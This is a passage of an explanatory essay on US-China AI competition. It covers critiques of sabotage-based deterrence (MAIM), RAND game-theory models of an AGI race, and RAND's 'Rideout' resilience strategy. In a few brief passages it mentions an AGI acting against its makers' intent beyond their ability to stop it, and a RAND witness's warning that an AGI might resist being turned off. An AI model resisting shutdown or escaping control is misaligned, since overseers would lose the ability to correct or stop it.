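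The most detailed criticism concerns how well governments can observe a rival's AI progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that watching chips and data centres is not enough, because new algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's model of January 2025 surprised American officials partly because the company had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. A government might miss such an advance and act too late, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack unnecessarily. More spying is a problematic remedy, because spies who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its technology.

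Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are often unreliable, so two governments could look at the same systems and each expect to win a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on visibility more than most policies do, because it calls for governments to attack based on what they see. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because, without inspections, the state making the threat does not know when to carry it out.

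The best candidate for a red line is the start of fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would clearly be justified once a huge fleet of AIs was designing the next generation on its own. But companies are approaching that point gradually. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described the importance of coding agents to AI engineering as arguably an early stage of it. A state could keep automating in small steps, none of which plainly justified an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that no single threshold is decisive, since China would have little to fear if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier but China's AI stayed nearly as good.

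Abecassis worries that a recursion, in which AI research no longer needs people, could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years, and that a vague red line can deter anyway. For example, American generals have indicated that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The example fits AI poorly because a grid failure is obvious at once, whereas a government watching a foreign laboratory may not know that a recursion has begun.

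Sabotage seems more likely to disrupt AI development than to prevent it. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis points out that engineers who discovered tampering could restore an earlier copy of their model. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them, though he admits that the sample is small. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja stress the supply chain for the best AI hardware, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. A delay that long might allow negotiations to begin.

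Katzke and Futerman admit that dispersed computing would hamper inspectors, and it would also weaken the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild what they lose or move to protected sites. A commenter on their article who defends MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised, and therefore vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but they still had nuclear forces that could survive an attack. A government that centralised its computing would be giving up protection for its main asset. Mazarr recommends instead that the United States disperse and harden its AI infrastructure.

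In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to a race, but they warn that if better defences ruled out covert sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable.

MAIM differs most from nuclear deterrence in whether a state can survive a rival's first move. A nuclear power with survivable forces can wait, but a state relying on MAIM has nothing equivalent. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, and would in effect hold a veto over the rival's strategy. A worried government would therefore have to act early, on whatever intelligence it had. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first.

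Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but that does not solve this problem, because a threat of preemption also has to stay usable. Existing nuclear weapons do not solve it either. The original paper says that MAIM would add to MAD rather than replace it, but it argues for sabotage partly on the grounds that superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear deterrent ineffective.

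The danger of escalation also affects whether the threat is believable. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China took that seriously, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington could go ahead despite China's threat. Rehman and colleagues instead fear that both sides would watch each other so nervously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

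Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the escalation ladder to prevent this. If both governments know the steps in advance, neither should mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. But they also recommend covert attacks because these leave few signs and can pass for ordinary technical failures. A government that takes an attack for a software fault won't know it is being warned to stop, and one that discovers the attack months later may see it as preparation for something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say attribution is unnecessary because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is behind it. That may hold before an attack, but afterwards an angry government will want to know whom to blame and may guess wrong.

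The broader defence of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is that there is no calmer alternative. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, sabotage is a milder response to a fear that states would have anyway. The argument is reasonable if governments come to expect that rivals' AI projects will end in domination or disaster.

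### MAIM in 2026

Mazarr's essay of early 2026 disputes that expectation. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists will still have to test discoveries and factories will have to make the products, so he expects no single moment that would offer one country absolute supremacy. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one, as AI companies hope.

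MAIM best fits a case in which AI progresses fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to notice and respond. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up and have little reason to risk an attack. If the improvement happens within days, they have strong reason to attack but no time to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that recursive AI improvement would take months or years, which would fit MAIM, but nobody has yet seen the process through to completion.

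Mazarr wrote of the United States and China that "neither side seems to be thinking this way". American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition, which fits Chan's testimony about Beijing's priorities. This is one analyst's reading of public evidence, and secret preparations could look different. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. But MAIM requires each side to know that the other is ready to use sabotage, so a secret ability is not enough.

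American chip policies are weak evidence of whether Washington has accepted MAIM, because export controls and subsidies for chip factories predate the paper and are also supported by people who reject the theory. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, endorse much of what the paper recommends on nonproliferation and competitiveness. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, has urged policymakers to adopt all three parts of the paper's strategy.

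MAIM may also not be mutual yet. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has no Chinese bid to deter, and MAIM is for now a forecast of how China would react to an American bid. That reaction depends on whether Beijing expects an American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power. The IAPS analysis lists this first among the premises that need more study.

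## RAND's game-theory models of the race

Whether a government should hold back in developing AGI depends partly on whether its rival will too. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where each side's result depends on what the other does. Strategists applied it to nuclear weapons early in the Cold War, and RAND researchers have now applied it to AGI. The researchers agree that two governments can each act sensibly and still end up in a race that leaves both worse off. But the researchers disagree about how easily the governments could get out of it, largely because they make different assumptions about what each side stands to gain and lose.

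### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other by talking. If both stay silent, they get short sentences, and if both talk, they get long ones. But if only one talks, that suspect goes free and the silent one gets the longest sentence. Each therefore does better by talking, whatever the other does, but when both talk, they spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

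A race can have the same structure. The values in this table are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone.

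A promise to hold back would not help by itself, because each country would gain by breaking it. But if a country faced an enforceable penalty of more than 1 point for racing, holding back would be its better choice whatever its rival did.

### When a race can end in disaster

The table leaves out the possibility that racing ends badly for everyone. Suppose, still as an illustration, that a race has a probability *d* of ending in a disaster worth 0 to both countries, whether one of them races or both do. A country that races alone now expects 4(1−*d*) instead of 4. Once *d* exceeds 1/4, that is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. With *d* at 1/2, the table becomes:

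| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, lists the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as three classic social dilemmas.

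Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, since a country that expects its rival to race gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. The better choice for each government depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 3*q* for holding back and 2*q* + 0.5(1−*q*) for racing, so holding back is better when *q* is greater than 1/3.

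The more dangerous a government thinks the race is, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back itself. With these payoffs, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent has to be about 78 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If it puts the chance at 75 per cent, it needs to be only about 11 per cent sure.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the common claim "if we don't build it, they will" treats racing as the best choice whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, racing is the best choice only for a government that thinks its rival is likely to race.

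The difference matters for diplomacy because it changes China's best reply if the United States visibly held back first. In the stag hunt above, China would do best to hold back as well, earning 3 points instead of the 2 it would get by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would do best to race, earning 4 points instead of the 3 it would get by holding back.

### The choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when the United States and China would face a prisoner's dilemma. It models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The paper defines AGI as a sharp break from existing AI, with materially different payoffs, and assumes that exactly one of the countries will build it. RAND announced the study on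 4 December 2025 in a newsletter, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B* for adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

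A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1−*x*. Its expected gain from speed is (0.5−*x*)(*A*−*B*), the extra chance multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and second. If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

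In this invented example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain from speed is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives one country's expected result when the shared cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

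At a cost of 10, a country gains by accelerating whatever its rival does, but at a cost of 30 it gains only if its rival accelerates too. If both accelerate, each still has a 50 per cent chance of being first, so they have only added the shared cost.

In the example, coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, but accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by only 25 percentage points, so the expected gain is 20. A shared loss of just over 20 is therefore enough to remove the incentive to accelerate alone. A government that weighed the danger against the full 80 would overestimate the case for speed.

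In the model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however high the cost *c*, because one country's acceleration is enough to impose the full cost on both. The other avoids none of it by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger. If it raised the shared cost from 10 to 40, a country whose rival was already accelerating would get 20 by joining in and 30 by staying out. The game would become chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

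### What changes when the game continues

Governments can change their pace during the race. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, repeating the game doesn't change the outcome if both sides know how many rounds there will be. Both will race in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They therefore have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can keep both sides cooperating, provided that they care enough about the future.

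The game ends once someone builds AGI, so Abraham and colleagues assume a fixed chance in each round that it arrives. In rounds when it does not, the countries earn a return from ordinary progress in AI. If they have to commit to one pace from the start, cooperation is easier when careful development earns higher returns than racing before AGI arrives, and when AGI is far enough away for those returns to matter.

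RAND's models also cover countries that can react to each other. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, then both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats therefore has a head start for only one round.

This can get the countries out of the dilemma in the example. With a shared cost of 10, both accelerate if they choose only once. If the interim returns are the same at either pace and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a one-round head start is worth a tenth of 20, or 2, but it sets off a race with a shared cost of 10. A country therefore gains from cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving in a single round exceeds 50 per cent.

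The grim trigger works only if the other country notices the cheating. If that took seven rounds, there would be a 52 per cent chance that AGI had already arrived, and the head start would be worth about 10.4, enough to make cheating worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation needs reliable ways for each country to check what the other is doing, even if both would prefer restraint.

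RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later study by Tobias Sytsma and a co-author, includes secret cheating as an option. In the first stage of its model, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In the second, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. A state that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. The study therefore recommends that governments treat licences, audits and registers of computing power as part of security policy.

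In this model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheat would suffer too. Only detection and punishment can deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first, and they become less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time is left to punish anyone. The study suggests preparing rewards or penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives. One example might be an agreement to share the benefits only with countries that had kept their word, though a country with a decisive military advantage could ignore it.

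Alarm about imminent AGI might make governments more willing to negotiate, but it would also make any agreement harder to enforce.

### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a bleaker result. The players are again the United States and China, and the game begins as a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

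In this version of the dilemma, sabotage replaces racing. It is a dominant strategy if two conditions hold. When its rival cooperates, a country must gain more from setting the rival back than it loses by giving up cooperation. When its rival sabotages it, the country must do better by striking back than by absorbing the damage. Each government then chooses sabotage even though it knows that both would be better off cooperating. Growth alone does not determine the outcome, because neither country can secure cooperation by itself.

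Root then adds "wonder weapons" to the game, which are destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Next he lets the countries play repeatedly, and then he allows preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repeating the game can make cooperation possible. Repetition helps when the victim of cheating can punish the cheat later. It may do harm if an early loss leaves the victim too weak to respond, because each side then has more to gain from acting first. Which case better describes AI depends on whether a lead lasts, and supporters and critics of a Manhattan Project for AGI disagree about that.

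Root finds conditions for cooperation only after he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what people want. Like Abraham and colleagues, he finds that a shared danger can make restraint rational if it is large enough to outweigh the advantage of winning. Neither paper needs to assume that the two governments like each other.

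Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), little sabotage takes place if the threat of it succeeds, whereas in Root's first game both countries carry out sabotage. Both depend on sabotage being effective. If sabotage only briefly delays a rival, as some critics of MAIM expect, it may not be worth giving up the gains from cooperation, and Root's equilibrium would no longer follow.

### Why racers cut safety

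RAND's 2025 study gives countries only two speeds, so it cannot show how much safety they would sacrifice. In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses any level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if it chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

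A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. It keeps cutting until the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning. Its rivals do the same, and each team's cuts give the others a reason to cut further. Teams have the most reason to cut safety when they differ little in capability, because a small cut can then decide the race. If capability makes almost no difference, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

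In these models, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With many competitors, a team will probably lose if it plays safe, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The main exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and adding competitors makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

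The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, which is twice as wide as the range for safety.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 | Chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Only their own capability | 33 per cent | 19 per cent |
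| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 23 per cent |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has to choose its safety level for an average race. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones have a reason to take more risk. When every team's capability is known, the leader can choose full safety if it is far ahead, but has to reduce safety if a rival is close behind. In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Full information can be safer than teams knowing only their own capabilities when enmity is low and capability matters little.

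Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation in 2013 was close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI or which approach would work. That is less true now that companies publish their models' test results, although nobody knows how far any company is from superintelligence.

RAND's advice that rivals should be able to check on each other concerns a different kind of information from this finding, so the two need not conflict. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are but have no agreement to enforce, so they can use that knowledge only to adjust how hard they race. In RAND's models, rivals need information about each other's conduct, such as whether one has secretly accelerated. In practice, an inspector who checked a country's conduct would probably learn something about its capability too. A good inspection system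 would therefore reveal as little as possible beyond whether the country is complying, and *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends investing in hardware and computing methods designed for that purpose.

The finding that lower enmity reduces risk is easier to turn into policy. In the stag hunt example, losing to a rival was as bad as a disaster, which means an enmity of 1. If a rival's safe AGI were worth even 0.5 to the loser, a government would need to be only 20 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 33 per cent. A believable promise to share the benefits of AGI could therefore make both countries less inclined to race.

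### How much the models can settle

The researchers choose the payoffs in these models, or work out what would follow from different ones, rather than measuring what the United States or China would gain or lose. This helps explain how people can use the same method to support different policies. In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Abraham and colleagues think the rational choice depends on whether the danger exceeds the gain from speed. Roussel and colleagues likewise calculate how harmful a disaster would have to be before racing or pausing served a state's interests.

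Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. Abraham and colleagues note that a country in second place might be able to copy the leader's work cheaply. *B* would then come close to *A*, and even a small danger would outweigh the gain from accelerating. Accelerating might also fail to improve a country's chances of winning if minor accidents caused a public backlash that slowed development.

The assumption that both governments see the risks in the same way is especially important. Suppose that, in the first worked example, Washington puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and Beijing puts it at 10 per cent. Beijing then expects 3.6 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it races too, because it expects 0.5 from racing and 0 from holding back. One confident government, whether Chinese or American, is therefore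 enough to start a race that the other thinks has an even chance of ending in disaster.

Treating each country as a single decision-maker also leaves out competition between companies within it. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, governments set the pace and companies follow. In the United States, however, private companies are building the most capable systems and competing with each other as well as with China. An American company that slowed down could lose customers and researchers to domestic rivals, even if China had agreed to a pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also uses a two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may need to be included as players.

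*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies as the players instead. It starts from a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

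In one pattern the paper studies, a firm that is behind always races. The leader moves a certain distance beyond what is safe, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Firms that are level pause unless they are already too far beyond the safety threshold, in which case they race. Under some conditions, however, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. A company's willingness to pause may therefore depend as much on its position as on its concern for safety, and coordination may be easier before the technology has moved far ahead of the means to control it.

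A model that brought the firms back into the rivalry between states would need many players with different goals. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that even the two governments may not share the same goal. If China cares mainly about putting AI to use, it would value *B* highly and have less reason to accelerate.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game with human players that is designed to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. Players bring their own beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive and how much risk to accept, whereas the mathematical models have to fix these in advance. The designers still decide what situations the players face, and by April 2026 early sessions had produced only initial observations and hypotheses.

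## RAND's strategy of preparing for any outcome

The advice from the game-theory models depends on what each country would gain from AGI, how soon AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, none of which anyone can measure yet. In April 2026 two other RAND researchers, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy meant to work whatever the answers turn out to be. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, such as a ruinous war with China, and to keep as many choices as possible open for its leaders afterwards. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

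### Five problems that pull against each other

RAND's work on this began in February 2025, when Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described five problems that AGI would create for American national security:

- The first country with AGI might use it to invent a "wonder weapon" that gave it a sudden and decisive military advantage.
- AGI might shift the balance of power more slowly, by making some economies, armed forces and societies far more effective than others.
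- People without scientific training might use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction.
- An AGI might act on its own in ways that its makers did not intend and could not easily stop.
- The pursuit of AGI might push countries towards war, even if nobody ever built it.

In March 2025, a RAND witness told lawmakers that an AGI might resist being turned off, an extreme version of the fourth problem (The Washington Times, 2025).

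Solving one of these problems can make another worse. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre says that a Manhattan Project for AGI makes perfect sense if the only goal is to keep the American lead, but it might spur China to race and so make the world less stable. A moratorium would address the danger of a rogue AI but could let China or another country get ahead and weaponize the technology. He wants any strategy to account for all five problems and "not over-optimize for any one".

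The paper did not predict when AGI would arrive. Mitre and Predd later called the threshold "potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. That is a reason to prepare early, since a government that waited for proof of AGI might wait too long.

In August 2025 another RAND paper examined where American and Chinese interests conflict and overlap across the five problems. It predicts that AGI will raise tensions, because it could change the balance of power or produce weapons that overwhelm a country's intelligence systems and cyber defences. But both governments want to avoid an unintended war, and neither can prevent the misuse of AGI on its own. A pathogen that a terrorist group designed with AI, for example, would spread to both countries. Cooperation would still need "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", according to a passage from the paper quoted in a RAND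 newsletter, and the researchers thought this effort should begin at once.

### Ambiguity or speed

The next month RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published the volume edited by Mitre and others. In it, Sarah Kreps fears a long period of uncertainty before AGI, but thinks AGI might make the world calmer once it arrives, by helping governments to predict events and avoid misunderstandings. Miles Brundage fears the race itself. He says that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the same habit could cause catastrophic security failures once their systems are more capable.

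Kreps and colleagues' editors think the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes governments less open with each other. If it does, the fast, transparent race Kreps prefers may not be possible, because a country would have to reveal the information its lead depended on.

Another contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence and is more concerned that it would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and help them turn a society against itself. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be recognisable, for example by running it on separate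 hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. But a state that wanted to surprise its rivals would have a strong incentive to disguise its military systems as civilian ones.

Mueller's chapter, the closest forerunner of Rideout, examines how a country could avert an attack on its AGI projects. Besides deterrence by denial and by punishment, Mueller considers offering the rival transparency or shared technology, so that it has more to gain by leaving the projects alone. Rideout relies mainly on deterrence by denial.

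### Mazarr's mutual restraint

In early 2026 Mazarr, who objected to the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), outlined an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI infrastructure and wider society harder to disrupt. Mazarr treats this last measure as the centre of the strategy. It includes dispersing and defending data centres, protecting power grids and other essential services, and training people to keep these services running when degraded.

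He bases his argument on the danger he expects, a series of separate emergencies such as an AI-designed pathogen, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI model that causes harm unprompted. He thought the first might come within months. Bombing Chinese data centres would do little about most of these emergencies, whereas better hospitals and more secure power grids would help regardless of who or what caused them.

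Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, the later RAND study, adds that the prospects for restraint depend on whichever rival has more to lose from transparency. It suggests that a country might even help its rival build the means to oversee the rival's own AI industry.

Two parts of Mazarr's plan, resilience and transparency, are hard to combine. Hiding and scattering data centres makes them safer from attack, but it also makes it harder for other countries to see how they are used. The promise not to attack fits better with resilience, because a government that doubts the promise can still feel safer if an attack would probably fail.

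### What Frelinger and Mueller propose

Frelinger and Mueller say the path to AGI is more like shooting rapids than rowing in a regatta. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about their paper, Mueller says that surviving such a race is a large part of the task, and that a government has only limited control over the current. Frelinger adds that nobody has mapped the river, so a route that looked safe may lead to a boulder.

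They object to a sprint because too much has to go right. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a review of their paper on an anonymous blog, they identify five assumptions behind it:

- The United States will reach AGI first.
- AGI will bring it advantages quickly.
- Rivals will not take destabilising action to prevent this.
- The advantages will amount to a lasting monopoly.
- The disruption to society will be manageable.

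Each of the five assumptions may be plausible, but a sprint relies on all of them. If they were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent (0.8^5). Each would have to be about 87 per cent likely for all five to have even odds. The assumptions are not independent, however. An advantage that comes quickly is probably more likely to last, which improves the odds. But a quicker and more lasting advantage also gives a rival more reason to attack before it arrives, as Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap*. That makes it less likely that rivals will let the sprint happen, which is another of the five assumptions.

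The strategy has two main parts. The first is to make the American AI industry more resilient. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. This means hardening, duplicating and spreading out data centres, and protecting the people who run them. The second is to develop ways to counter new Chinese weapons and military systems that use AI, so that a sudden advance does not tempt Beijing into aggression.

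As the anonymous reviewer describes it, the plan would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up work on countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad. The Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate them.

An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would set up an AGI Preparedness Initiative in the Pentagon, whose tasks would include developing countermeasures against adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities. That task closely matches the second part of Rideout, though RAND's paper may not have inspired the amendment.

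The strategy might change how a president responds to the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times at RAND. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A president who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest has little choice but to race to build it first or stop the Chinese programme, while one who expects the United States to withstand a period of Chinese superiority can protect American laboratories, prepare countermeasures and wait to see whether the programme works.

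### What "rideout" meant in the Cold War

Frelinger and Mueller took the term from nuclear strategy, where a country that could survive an attack did not have to launch its missiles as soon as it detected the enemy's. They use it more loosely, to describe a change that took more than a decade. In the 1950s, many Americans feared a surprise attack that would destroy their nuclear forces. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had arsenals that could survive one, and crises became less intense because neither government had to act at once. Frelinger describes the benefit as being able to put off starting a nuclear war for another day.

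Nuclear history supports the idea that resilience gives leaders time. It also suggests that the transition to resilience can be dangerous, since the Cuban missile crisis happened in the middle of it.

However, resilience deters attacks on data centres less than attacks on nuclear forces, because a data centre that survives can keep running AI models but can't retaliate as a missile submarine could. Protecting data centres may convince China that sabotage is pointless, but the threat of retaliation would have to come from elsewhere, probably still from nuclear weapons. Mazarr likewise wants the United States to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools.

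### If the first country really does win

The most important objection is that resilience may only delay defeat. The anonymous reviewer points out that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. If a Chinese AGI rapidly designed better successors, the United States could keep every data centre intact and still fall hopelessly behind. According to the reviewer, RAND answers that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually, organisations may be slow to use it, and fast followers may catch up. These are reasons to doubt that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage, but they do not help much if it does.

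Resilience could still help the United States if China took the lead. Suppose fully automated AI research lets each country do ten years' research in a year, and China begins six months earlier. China would be five years of research ahead when the United States began. But if both then advanced at the same speed, the United States would reach each new level only six months after China. It would have to get through those six months, and the months that followed, without China using its lead to cripple American research or disarm the country.

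How much rideout would help depends on how useful a Chinese lead in AGI would be in war. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome a well-protected nuclear force, China could become much richer and stronger and still be unable to invade or disarm the United States. Rideout would then be most useful, because it would protect the American programme while the United States caught up. If AGI could disarm a nuclear power within weeks, hardened data centres would make little difference.

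An economic lead raises a similar problem over a longer period. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages. A rival can wait out temporary gains, but self-reinforcing advantages would keep growing while it waited.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy leaves American companies free to develop AI as fast as they like, so it does not require the United States to risk coming second by holding back. Protecting the companies' laboratories would also help to preserve any lead they have. But because Rideout does not limit the speed of development, it would do little about the danger Brundage describes. A company could be safe from Chinese sabotage and still lose control of its own system. Mueller says that he and Frelinger concentrate on international conflict and that AI raises other concerns too. Of the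 problems on Mitre and Predd's list, Rideout mainly addresses wonder weapons and instability, so it would need other policies alongside it.

### The price of resilience

The reviewer quotes the paper as calling Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy" and finds little support for the claim. Backup data centres cost money, and hardening systems takes engineers away from improving models. New agencies are meant to speed up decisions but may compete with existing ones and cause delays.

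The cost of Rideout depends largely on which attacks the country wants to survive. Better cybersecurity and spare copies of models are cheap compared with data centres that could withstand missiles. Protecting the whole US AI industry to that standard would make Rideout expensive, and slow underground construction would hold back the technological progress that Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting.

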